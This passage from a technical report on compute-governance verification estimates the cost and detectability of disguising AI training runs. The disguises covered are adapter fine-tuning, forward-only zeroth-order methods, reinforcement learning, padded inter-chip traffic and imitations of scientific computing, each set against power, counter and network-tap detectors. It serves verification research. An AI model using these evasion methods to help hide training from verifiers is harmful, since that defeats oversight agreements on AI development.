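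The detector often labeled these recordings as inference even though the backward pass was not rare in them. Training ran at 31–66% of the speed of full fine-tuning on the four listed models. If adapter training needs two thirds of the arithmetic and runs equally efficiently, its forward and backward passes took up roughly 20–44% of the chip's time, and the backward pass alone about half of that. The detector therefore seems to depend heavily on the update and to recognize the backward pass rather poorly.

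Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that looks for the update directly. It measures the depth of the deepest brief dip in the current:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median)

A recording that the detector has labeled as inference is relabeled as training if the depth of the dip exceeds a threshold and most of the signal in the dip is at low frequencies. The frequency condition excludes dips caused by idle chips, which are dominated by high-frequency noise. The thresholds ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across versions of the detector, and the median depth in the disguised runs was about 0.68. With the rule, detection rose to 98–100% for the detector trained on other disguises and to 90–100% for the one trained without any.

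The rule works because the lowest point in a recording does not change when an operator adds more inference around it. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing this disguise succeed, so the 98–100% is not really a result for an unseen disguise. That figure is also weak evidence about windows that contain no update.

Gargiulo and Kulp chose the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add some. With five-second windows, each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate would mean about 173 more false alarms per chip per day.

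On-chip counters were less effective against this kind of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which uses them, caught a similar disguise, built with knowledge of an earlier version of the detector, only 42.6% of the time.

### What an adapter gives up

The throughput penalty does not measure the loss of capability. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that the disguise reduces "optimization flexibility", because the operator can change only a limited set of parameters. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million parameters, while a typical adapter for it, made from two thin matrices with 16 columns each, has 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

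Training an adapter is often enough for fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab found. But pretraining has to give useful values to all the parameters, and until that is done, an adapter has nothing useful to correct. The 34–69% penalty therefore applies to hiding some kinds of fine-tuning, not to hiding the pretraining of a frontier model.

Many of the runs that this disguise could hide would be legal under Scher and colleagues' treaty text, which allows up to 10^23 FLOP of further training for models that predate the agreement. Training an adapter on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 70 billion = 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so reaching that limit would take roughly 360 billion tokens. Most fine-tuning uses far less text, and a small adapter probably couldn't absorb that much. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, since it can use a lot of computing and adapters work well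 for it.

### Training with forward passes alone

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader cannot avoid the energy used by the backward pass. This holds for ordinary training, but some methods update the weights without a backward pass.

The simplest are called zeroth-order methods. The chips nudge all the parameters θ a small distance ε in a random direction d, measure the loss L, and then measure it again after a nudge in the opposite direction. The difference gives the slope along d, and the parameters move downhill by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

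c = [L(θ + εd) − L(θ − εd)] / 2ε

θ ← θ − ηcd

Evolution strategies are closely related. They try many random changes to the model, score each changed model on a task, and move the parameters toward the changes that scored well.

A step of this kind can run almost as fast as inference. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, timed one on a 14-billion-parameter model at 92.99 milliseconds, 1.16% longer than the same inference without training. Across 15 models, the difference was 1.6–10.2%. When the chips were also serving requests, throughput was within 1–3% of its level with ordinary inference in the background. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reached up to 91% of the throughput of pure inference.

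Several of the traces that monitors rely on would shrink or vanish. The chips need no memory for gradients or for the intermediate results that a backward pass uses. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) puts the memory needed to train a 30-billion-parameter model at about 60 gigabytes, compared with 600 for ordinary training. Changing the parameters moved 1,093 gigabytes of data per step until Li and Ding cut this to 1.35, purely to save time. Gargiulo and Kulp think heavy memory traffic causes the dip during an ordinary update, so the dip might be much smaller here.

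#### Why the steps teach so little

These speeds are relative to inference. Two forward passes also take about a third less arithmetic than an ordinary training step, but the model learns less from them because each pair measures the slope in only one direction, and there are as many directions as parameters.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting error for the method that Sarkar and colleagues use. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, if the loss is roughly linear over the distance of a nudge, averaging over K random directions gives

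(average squared error) / (squared length of the true gradient) ≈ mn / K

For the 16.8-million-parameter matrix in the adapter example, the squared error is about 17,000 times the squared length of the gradient even with 1,000 directions. Kaya and Hashemi found a way to halve the error with the same number of evaluations, which is useful but does not change how the error grows with the size of the model.

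Zeroth-order fine-tuning often takes 10 to 100 times as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning. With batches of equal size, that comes to about 7 to 67 times as much arithmetic. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, also found that methods without backpropagation save memory but require more computation and take longer to converge.

The best figure for pretraining comes from a tiny model that Sarkar and colleagues trained to predict text one character at a time. Their largest experiment evaluated more than a million random changes per update and used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary training. It reached a slightly lower loss, 3.40 bits per byte compared with 3.58, so the ratio does not compare equally good models. The two runs also used different kinds of network, and the ordinary one used a basic optimizer. With only two evaluations per update, the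 method did much worse.

If the factor of 180 held for large models, the 28-hour run on 10,000 H100s that reaches 10^24 FLOP would take seven months. The extra operations might also count toward a limit on training, and a run that needed 6 × 10^21 FLOP by ordinary methods would need more than 10^24. The factor could easily be higher for a frontier model because of how the error grows. It could also fall, since researchers are working on the problem, for example in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026). For now, forward-only pretraining seems to require far too much computation to be a practical disguise for a frontier run.

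#### Fine-tuning is different

For some kinds of fine-tuning, avoiding the backward pass seems to require no extra computation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They changed all the parameters but needed only 30 random variants of the model per update. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning run, even though they tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model.

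Sarkar and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on the same hardware for the same length of time. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% with evolution strategies and 23% with GRPO. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 chips, and its accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 7% to 33%.

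These results are hard to reconcile with the error formula unless fine-tuning is much easier than the formula suggests. Presumably a pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs, and many different small changes will bring it out. The results also come from a favorable setting, with tasks whose answers a computer can check and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues mostly used recurrent language models, which leave more memory free for testing many variants at once. On the more common Transformer models, they found performance similar to GRPO's, which would still mean little or no extra computation.

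None of the three teams that built detectors tested them on forward-only training. Rahman and Tajdari analyze nine "forward-only" configurations, but these are ordinary inference on an image-recognition network. The facility tracker might have the best chance of detecting forward-only training, because the chips in Sarkar and colleagues' method still finish each round together, although exchanging scores instead of gradients should shorten the pauses. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk inference, which also repeats synchronized forward passes, may have a rhythm like that of training. If so, the tracker could flag both forward-only training and genuine bulk inference.

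A verifier therefore has no measurements showing that its instruments would detect this kind of fine-tuning, and no reason to assume that a large computing overhead would deter it.

### Reinforcement learning already contains inference

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps the backward pass, but the chips spend much of each step generating the answers that the model will learn from.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in a training step. In their own tests it took 49%, or 58% when the answers were longer. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64%, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%. Two thirds is a reasonable typical figure,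 and the share is higher for tasks with long answers. Generation closely resembles inference, since operators run it on the same software that serves users. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits it, as it does in most serving.

This gives the operator a head start over someone diluting ordinary training. Let s be the share of time that the run already spends on work other than generation, and a the smaller share that the operator wants a monitor to find. Adding inference to get from s to a takes

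extra time = s/a − 1

For ordinary training, s is 1. Reducing training to 30% of the chip's time takes 233% more time, and reducing it to 10% takes 900% more. A reinforcement learning run that is 70% generation is already at 30%, and reducing it to 10% takes 200% more time.

The advantage is smaller than the formula suggests, because the training often comes in one long block. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), a run on 64 H200 chips spent 104 to 115 seconds per step on the update phase, which includes the forward and backward passes. That is long enough to fit 20 consecutive five-second windows, or three 30-second windows, of nothing but training. A detector that works on undisguised training should recognize these windows, however much text the chips generated beforehand. Systems that generate and train at the same time usually use different chips for each job, which gives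 a monitor on a training chip even more training to detect. Generation helps hide training mainly from instruments that measure many chips together, such as a facility meter.

An operator could try to spread training steps through the generation of answers, but this may affect learning. Gholipour and colleagues explain that when the two overlap, later updates use answers from older versions of the model, and the operator has to limit or correct for the mismatch. How much computing this would add to a disguise is unknown.

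The generation phase may also produce its own pattern in power use. A server for ordinary users fills each free slot with a new request, but a synchronous reinforcement learning step has to wait for its slowest answers. In one step that *EfficientRollout* describes, half of the answers were complete within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 123 seconds. Power use should therefore fall toward the end of each generation phase and recover when training begins. This cycle can last minutes, which is much too slow for Kimpson and colleagues' tracker, but it might be useful for a different detector.

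Operators also have a commercial reason to reduce the share of time spent on generation. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* tests a faster way to generate text, which cut the generation phase from 100 seconds to 57 in one setting and from 134 to 87 in another. The training phase stayed at about 31 seconds. As generation gets faster, an operator who wants to disguise training as inference as well as before has to add useless inference or give up the speedup.

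The three detector studies do not include reinforcement learning either. The closest test is probably Rahman and Tajdari's "online learning" disguise, which makes a model that learns as it runs look like inference. Their detector detected it 57% of the time when trained only on undisguised work, and every time after training on other disguises. This is encouraging for a verifier with trustworthy on-chip readings, but the test covered only one version of the disguise, which lacked the long generation phases of a real reinforcement learning run.

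## The cost of padding or reshaping communication between chips

A training run that fits on one chip creates no network traffic between chips, but a large run spreads over thousands of chips that have to exchange data at every step. An operator could try to disguise this exchange by padding it with dummy data or by changing when the chips send it. Both methods seem to take little computing time, but they also seem rather ineffective, because padding can only add traffic, and training already produces far more of it than inference.

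### What crosses the links

In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, each copy has 140 GB of gradients to share at every training step. It also gets back 140 GB of averages, so the exchange moves 280 GB per copy per step. (A common alternative, in which the copies pass data around a ring, moves more.)

When the same model serves users, only text has to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token, which is enough to identify any entry in a vocabulary of 128,000. A million tokens therefore take up about 2.1 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the traffic from one training step.

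They also estimated rates for Llama 3.1 405B, with each copy spread across 128 H100s. In training, each copy would send 131 GB of gradients per second and receive the same amount. In inference, it would receive about 85 KB of prompts per second or send about 17 KB of answers per second. The gradient traffic is about 1.5 million times the prompt traffic.

Real services send much more than bare tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a service streaming one token at a time wraps each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At the paper's assumed rate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 128 chips would send out 51 megabytes a second. Llama's gradient traffic would still be about 2,600 times as large.

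The gap also depends on what the operator trains and how. Training a LoRA adapter with 1% as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model would require exchanging only 2.8 GB per step. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that training methods that communicate less could cut the 1.5-million-fold gap to about 150-fold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that monitoring such traffic on the public internet would favor evaders.

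### Traffic inside a server

This contrast between training and inference applies to traffic between separate copies of a model. Within a copy, the chips have to exchange intermediate results during inference too, because a large model does not fit on one chip. In Llama 3.1 405B, each token passes from layer to layer as a list of 16,384 numbers, which takes up 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Moving a million tokens from one group of layers to the next therefore takes 33 gigabytes, not 2 megabytes. If each layer is also split across chips, the chips have to combine results inside every layer, which adds more traffic.

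Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that the amount of traffic within a server is useful for distinguishing training from inference. Serving a large model may already keep the links between chips busy, so an operator may not need padding to explain the traffic.

The direction of traffic might be more informative. Training sends errors back through the layers, whereas inference sends intermediate results forward and returns only the newly generated token to the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment that lets data flow only one way between groups of chips. This equipment would probably have to be custom-built, and they don't know how easily an operator could get around it. It also would not stop an operator from training a smaller model within one group.

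Patterns in the traffic may reveal more than its volume. *NVBleed* (2025) used a spy program on a machine with several chips to record indirect signs of activity on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and recognized particular scientific codes and neural networks from the recordings. But it tested only known programs on small machines, and nobody was trying to disguise the traffic.

### What padding would have to do

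An operator could send dummy data between chips during permitted work, so that inference always looks as busy as training. To match Llama's average gradient traffic, each chip would have to send about 1 GB a second. Connections between data center chips often exceed 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, so the dummy data would take up about 2% of the link. The operator would pay mainly for energy, as long as the dummy data did not interfere with users' requests.

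However, the padded inference cluster would carry thousands of times, or even a million times, as much traffic between copies as its users' text requires. A verifier would have good reason to ask what the extra data was for. The operator would also have to pad every inference chip before any training began, or the verifier would see the traffic jump.

The other approach is to spread the training traffic evenly over each step, which removes the bursts without reducing the total volume. The only penalty is extra energy use if the chips can keep computing while the data moves. Otherwise, training is delayed because the chips must wait for the averaged gradients before they can begin the next step.

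Suppose each chip must send V of real data and P of padding per step over a link with speed C. Let A be the time per step in which it can send data without holding up the computation, and T the original length of the step. Padding causes no delay while (V + P)/C is less than A. Beyond that point,

extra time = [(V + P)/C − A] / T

In the Llama example, each chip sends 6.3 GB in a 6.2-second step. If it can send data for half of the step without delaying anything, a 50 GB/s link can carry 155 GB in that time. The operator could then add more than 20 times as much padding as real data before training slowed.

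Real clusters have less spare bandwidth, because the same links carry other traffic and rarely run at full speed. If chips spent the whole non-computing part of each step waiting for the exchange (20–45% in the model that Kimpson and colleagues used), sending the data at half speed would add 20–45% to the training time. With the ideal link in the Llama example, it would add about 2%. There seems to be no published measurement of how much padding or reshaping slows a real training run, so it is hard to say where in this range the slowdown would fall.

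Delaying messages can slow computation far more than adding data to them. Suppose the operator holds every message for 10 milliseconds to keep to a fixed schedule. If a one-second training step waits for one exchange, it becomes 1% longer. But if the chips split each layer of a 100-layer model and have to wait for one another 400 times, the step becomes four seconds longer and training takes five times as long. During inference, 200 of these waits per token would add two seconds to every token. A fixed schedule is therefore much more practical for messages between copies of a model than for messages within one copy.

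Research on disguising internet traffic offers a loose analogy for this trade between bandwidth and delay. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), padding the traffic of internet-connected devices made it harder to classify, but the disguises could increase the amount of data, the delay and the processing time. *obfsgen* (2026) describes a tool that makes a private connection resemble ordinary traffic. Running it constantly uses bandwidth for padding even when the user is idle. The paper also warns that a disguise can make traffic easier to identify if normal traffic has no reason to behave that way. An inference cluster might have the same problem if its links were equally busy at noon and at four in the morning.

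Padding does not help evade a limit on bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart give an example limit of 125 kilobytes a second in each direction between groups of 128 chips. At that rate, one ordinary exchange of Llama's gradients would take 75 days, and any dummy data would make it take longer.

This limit would also burden honest operators. Loading the model would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that occasionally opens a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Images and video might need more bandwidth than the slow connection provides. Even text could exceed the limit. At the speed that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 128 chips would produce 544 kilobytes of bare tokens a second, more than four times the limit. Compression would help, since Scher and Thiergart think that tokens could take up less than one bit each.

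### Disguised training on several chips

Rahman and Tajdari tested four disguises on multi-chip machines: two versions of online learning and two of dilution with inference. One of the dilution versions also spread inter-chip traffic over time.

| Disguise | Detection rate before training on other disguises | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 100% | 100% |
| Online learning, with gradient accumulation | 99–100% | 100% |
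| Dilution with inference | 87–94% | 99.6% |
| Dilution with inference, with traffic spread over time | 72% | 100% |

Spreading the traffic may have helped against the first detector but did not help against the retrained one. The slowdown is unknown, as it is for their other disguises.

The 99.6–100% result is weaker evidence about unseen disguises than it looks. When the detector was tested on one of the four disguises, its training examples included the other three and single-chip versions of the same ideas. An operator with a substantially different way of reshaping traffic might evade detection more often.

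The detector also probably did not measure the traffic itself. Rahman and Tajdari attribute its success partly to patterns in NVLink traffic, but none of their nine on-chip counters measures NVLink. The counters record traffic only on PCIe, the slower connection between a chip and the rest of the computer. The detector may have picked up the effects of communication on power and memory use. If so, the experiment does not show whether reshaped traffic would evade an instrument that measures the links directly.

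Rahman and Tajdari did not test clusters of more than eight chips, but they expect training on them to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication. The calculations for Llama are consistent with this, but large clusters use different connections between servers.

### Network taps inside the data center

A network tap copies or records the data passing along a link. Baker and colleagues consider placing taps between chips or between servers.

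A tap between chips would capture the most data, including the exchanges within a server. But it would have to keep up with terabytes of data a second, and installing it would require modifying or replacing some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the machine. A tap between servers would be easier to build, because the equipment is more standardized and carries around 100 GB a second. It would capture the gradients that copies of a model on different servers exchange, but it would miss a training run that stayed inside one server.

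Recording everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on the link, so Baker and colleagues propose keeping a random sample. Even keeping one part in a thousand from a fully used link of 100 gigabytes a second would produce 8.6 terabytes a day. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server and one tap per server, would produce up to 108 petabytes a day.

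A verifier could instead count the bytes that pass. Recording an eight-byte count every millisecond produces less than a gigabyte a day per tap. But padding changes the byte count. A verifier that samples the content should be harder to fool, because the dummy data would have to resemble something the permitted work could produce.

Baker and colleagues want to compare the sampled data, which includes the instructions sent to the chips, with the code the operator says it is running. They say this analysis is an unsolved problem. Encryption is another obstacle, because the operator would have to turn it off or give the verifier's analysis limited access to the keys.

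A verifier can also check one source of evidence against another. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists traffic between chips among several possible sources and suggests using power readings to check the others. Padding that made traffic look right would then also have to be consistent with the chips' power draw.

### A tap at the edge of the data center

The design by Cankaya and colleagues records only the data that enters and leaves the data center. A device at the boundary computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The operator keeps the data and the verifier keeps the hashes, so the verifier can choose a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and compare the results. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 random records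 would give a 96% chance of finding a false one.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips serving streamed text would send out about 40 GB of data a second. Over a year, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. These are upper bounds that assume a separate hash for every token, and hashing tokens in groups would greatly reduce the verifier's storage. Even at the upper bound, the operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center.

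This tap does not by itself reveal training, because gradients travel between chips inside the building and never reach the boundary. Training the 70-billion-parameter model for 10,000 steps would move 2.8 petabytes per copy, none of which the tap would record. The training text does have to enter the data center, but a trillion tokens take up only about two terabytes, and the design is not meant to stop covert communication coming in.

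The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly extracting the results. It overwrites parts of outgoing messages that could carry a hidden signal and holds messages briefly so they leave on a fixed schedule. A delay of around 10 milliseconds hardly matters to someone reading an answer, but the same delay between chips that share a layer could slow the computation drastically.

The main weakness is the text that the model generates. Repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same output, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly reproducible would prevent most of this leakage, and they cite recent evidence that it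 can be done with little slowdown.

An operator could also leave the new model inside and use it there, though its answers might then fail the check against the declared model. Cankaya and colleagues say that if the results of hidden computation can be sent out with very little data, detecting it requires other evidence, such as taps between the chips, which they plan to describe in later work. The edge records could still indirectly rule out a large training run if the work they confirm accounts for nearly all of the chips' computing time.

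## The cost of passing training off as scientific computing

If the rules allow scientific computing, an operator can also disguise training as a simulation or another non-AI program, and the verifier will encounter more legitimate programs that look like training.

### How simulations differ from training

For now, precision is still the clearest difference. AI chips are much slower with the 64-bit (double-precision) numbers that many simulations need than with the 8-bit numbers that training can use. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the chipmaker AMD, puts the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 at 40 trillion double-precision operations a second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, a ratio of about 112. On the B300, a later version of the chip, the ratio is nearly 7,700.

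Simulations also tend to do less arithmetic than training does on each byte they fetch from memory. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 8-bit numbers, a typical operation in training, takes about 2,700 operations per byte moved. A Fourier transform of 16.8 million points in double precision takes about two. It needs about 120 operations per point, but each point occupies 16 bytes, and the chip has to read and write the whole set at least twice because it does not fit in on-chip memory.

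Training also usually moves more data between chips than a simulation does. A chip that simulates a cube of 512 × 512 × 512 cells only has to exchange data for the cells on its faces, about 1% of the total. With five double-precision values per cell, it sends 63 megabytes per time step to a few neighbors. Each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has to share 140 gigabytes of gradients per training step. The gap in traffic per second is smaller, because a simulation may take many steps a second. It may vanish for programs built on large Fourier transforms, in which every chip sends most of its data to the others.

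How often a workload repeats is the least reliable way to tell training from simulation. A simulation's time step can last anywhere from milliseconds to many seconds, and some simulations will repeat about once a second, as training does.

### Differences that are fading

Precision is becoming less useful as a sign of innocent work, because software can now get double-precision results from low-precision hardware. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each double-precision matrix into several low-precision ones, multiplies those on the chip's tensor cores (the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI), and combines the products. One version replaces each double-precision matrix multiplication with about 16 multiplications of 8-bit matrices.

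*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) reports that Nvidia added this kind of emulation to its standard mathematical library in October 2025, and that the US Department of Energy has named it as a fallback for accurate simulation on AI-oriented hardware. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) found that emulation made double-precision matrix multiplication up to 2.3 times as fast on a GB200. An operator may therefore have an innocent reason to fill a chip with 8-bit matrix multiplication.

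But this excuse would fit few programs. Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled 47 configurations of 11 scientific applications and benchmarks, and estimated that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. AMD has a commercial interest in this debate, and *FP8 is All You Need* argues for using emulation much more widely. Still, the scheme speeds up only large, dense matrix multiplications, and most simulations spend their time on other operations. A verifier could ask an operator which program needs the emulation and check whether that program multiplies large matrices.

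The difference in memory traffic may also shrink because of changes in chip design. Memory speed limits most simulations on current chips, but newer chips have faster memory and, in many cases, slower double-precision units. Nvidia advertises its Vera Rubin systems at more than 7,000 petaflops for AI and 5 petaflops of native double precision. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of scientific code and projected that arithmetic would limit about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on AMD's MI455X. Like training, simulations on such chips would keep the arithmetic units busy and spend less time waiting for memory.

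### Ordinary work on a supercomputer

The best data on permitted scientific work comes from Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer that uses Nvidia A100 chips. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, analyzes 75,703 jobs that ran there in March 2025. Memory speed limited 81% of the jobs. The largest group, 44%, used only the double-precision units.

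A verifier should not use the 81% figure to rule out training. Cankur and colleagues divided each job's double-precision operations by its memory traffic, so a training run that did almost no double-precision arithmetic would also count as limited by memory. They found similar proportions for other arithmetic formats, but each of those tests also counts operations in only one format.

AI programs do most of their 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores, so AI work was not necessarily rare even though only 178 jobs made noticeable use of the chip's half-precision units. About 28% of jobs used the tensor cores, though some of these were probably simulations, since an A100's tensor cores can also multiply double-precision matrices.

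The jobs that used only double precision kept their chips active 36% of the time on average. If training normally keeps a chip active all the time, a run that paused often enough to match this average would take 2.8 times as long. But an operator could instead imitate some of the busier permitted jobs, which kept their chips active more than 70% of the time and mostly ran quite steadily. Matching 70% activity would add only 43% to the training time.

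A verifier with a facility meter would most need to know how many of these jobs had a rhythm close to once a second. The data cannot show this because Perlmutter's monitoring system takes readings only every 10 seconds.

### Imitating Fourier transforms and mining

Rahman and Tajdari made training imitate two kinds of non-AI work, Fourier transforms and cryptocurrency mining. A detector built without examples of disguised training caught only 18–27% of it. With examples of other disguises, but neither of these two, the detector caught 99.1%. Detection of a related disguise, which alternated training with other work, rose from 34–36% to 100%.

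The low initial rates may be partly due to the two-stage design that Rahman and Tajdari recommend. The first stage separates AI from non-AI work. It relies heavily on absolute levels of power and memory use, which an operator can adjust. If training passes as non-AI work at this stage, it never reaches the second stage, which is designed to recognize training.

The 99.1% figure is encouraging for verifiers, but it covers only one imitation of each kind. Rahman and Tajdari also built all their disguises in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. They did not test rewriting the low-level programs that run on the chip, which could allow a closer imitation.

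They did not report how much the imitations slowed training either. The slowdown must depend on which features of the permitted work the operator has to copy. The speeds of the chips allow rough estimates, with training in 8-bit numbers as the baseline.

| Feature that the training has to copy | Approximate training time |
|---|---|
| The average activity of double-precision jobs on Perlmutter | 2.8 times as long |
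| Little or no use of the tensor cores, as in mining | 30 times as long on an H100 |
| Double-precision arithmetic | 112 times as long on a B200, 7,700 times on a B300 |
| The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in a large Fourier transform | 160 times as long on an H100 |

The last estimate follows from the ratio of two operations per byte. An H100 can move 3.35 terabytes a second to and from memory, which at that ratio allows about 6.3 trillion operations a second, compared with about 990 trillion at half of the chip's 8-bit peak. At the lower rate, a run that would otherwise reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours on 10,000 H100s would need about six months.

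Rahman and Tajdari's imitations probably slowed training far less than this. None of their nine counters measures precision, tensor-core activity or the number of operations, so the training only had to match the imitated workload on coarser measures. An operator could also run real Fourier transforms or cryptocurrency mining beside the training. The slowdown would then be calculated the same way as for any other cover work, though mining would earn back some of the money.

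A verifier could therefore greatly increase the computing needed for imitation by measuring more. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding a counter for tensor-core activity. This is practical, since operators of the Perlmutter supercomputer already collect such readings from every node with AI chips. Emulating high-precision arithmetic on tensor cores would weaken the test, because some simulations would then have a reason to use those cores heavily.

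All four of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises imitate inference, so there is no comparable test of training disguised as scientific computing against a current probe. Their recordings include 25 non-AI programs, among them Fourier transforms, sorting and 8-bit matrix multiplication, but each ran a single operation in a constant loop. A real simulation alternates between several operations and pauses to exchange data, which could make it look more like a training step.

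### Permitted work that looks like training

Verifiers also have to deal with innocent work that resembles training. In Rahman and Tajdari's test of arithmetic intensity, 101 of 286 non-training configurations (35.3%) overlapped with training, and all 101 were AI models running forward passes. Some image-recognition models entered training's range just because they processed larger batches. The test included no scientific programs, so it doesn't show how often simulations would overlap. Most Fourier transforms would probably fall below the range, but programs that multiply large matrices could fall inside it.

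Kimpson and colleagues found a more serious overlap in simulated power readings. They set three detectors so that ordinary inference would trigger each one 1% of the time, then tried five loads that train no model:

- complete training steps that throw away each update
- gradient calculations with no optimizer update
- a non-AI program with a cycle like that of training
- a power controller switching between two levels
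- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

Every detector classified every load as training at least 97% of the time.

This result was nearly inevitable, because the simulation gave the first load exactly the same power pattern as real training, and the second and third slightly altered versions of it. No detector can tell two loads apart if it has only their readings and those readings are the same. The experiment did not measure how many real simulations have a rhythm like that of training, and an honest operator would have little reason to run the first load.

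The power controller may be less of a problem in a large data center, because the controllers on different chips should not act in unison. Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of about 0.4 cycles a second from the power management of a real A100. Across 10,000 chips, however, the controllers' combined power swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for synchronized training. Regular waves of inference and large simulations are harder to dismiss because they can affect thousands of chips at once.

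### Why look-alikes make disguise cheaper

When a permitted program keeps causing false alarms, the verifier has to either tolerate its readings or investigate them. Tolerating them reduces the computing needed to disguise training, because the operator only has to make training resemble the permitted program that is already most like it.

Suppose a detector gives pure inference a score of 0, pure training a score of 1, and a mixture a score equal to training's share of the time. If the detector flags anything above 0.2, the operator can train for at most 20% of the time, so the run takes five times as long as undisguised training. If the rules also permit a simulation that scores 0.5, the verifier has to raise the threshold to 0.5, and the disguised run takes only twice as long. If a permitted program scores 1, the threshold has to rise to 1, and the operator can train without a disguise.

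Narrower exceptions can have the same effect. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could list the harmless rhythms at each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do with known interference, but they point out that an operator who knew the list could move the training rhythm to one of those frequencies. Slowing training from one step per second to 0.4 steps per second would take batches about 2.5 times as large. In the earlier model of batch size, going from steady steps of 8 small batches to steps of 20 takes about 55% more tokens if the noise scale is 14, but 8% more if it is 140. It would help the verifier to make an exception for a rhythm only when it is weak, since a large training run produces a strong one.

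Investigating every look-alike avoids this discount but makes more work for inspectors and honest operators. On a machine as busy as Perlmutter, checking just 1% of jobs would mean about 24 investigations a day. Comparing the readings with recordings of declared work does not remove the problem. Kimpson (2026) found in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that such a check also flags permitted work missing from the recordings.

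### Rules for non-AI work

An agreement can reduce the overlap by deciding where and how operators may run non-AI programs. Baker and colleagues list several options.

The simplest option is to move scientific computing to other hardware, such as ordinary processors. The Perlmutter supercomputer already has 3,072 nodes without AI chips and 1,792 with them. The move would slow the many simulations that benefit from AI chips, but the slowdown may shrink as those chips lose their double-precision hardware. The verifier could then treat any non-AI work in an AI data center as a violation, and would no longer have to tolerate workloads there that could be either science or disguised training.

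Alternatively, the operator could do the same task with a neural network, which would let the verifier check it as AI work. Running the network counts as inference, but someone has to train it first, so the agreement would need to allow for that training.

If simulations stay on AI chips, the verifier could develop a way to check each kind of program. Baker and colleagues suggest adapting a method for verifying training, in which the operator saves intermediate results and the verifier repeats parts of the computation. Simulations seem well suited to this because they advance step by step from one saved state to the next. Repeating a random 1% of the steps would take roughly 1% of the original computing. But a data center may run hundreds of different programs, and each kind would need its own check.

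The verifier could also classify a job as non-AI from its code, the way it moves data or the layout of the cluster. Code is probably the best evidence, provided the verifier can confirm that the chips are running it. For work that is not sensitive, such as much academic climate research, the operator could let inspectors see everything. That would not be acceptable for weapons research or commercially valuable simulations.

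Restricting precision, as Scher and colleagues' treaty text would allow, could be a strong addition. Training on a B200 cluster limited to native double-precision arithmetic would be about 112 times slower, even if a monitor couldn't recognize it as training. But the restriction would also rule out emulated double precision, which newer AI chips are supposed to use for many demanding simulations.

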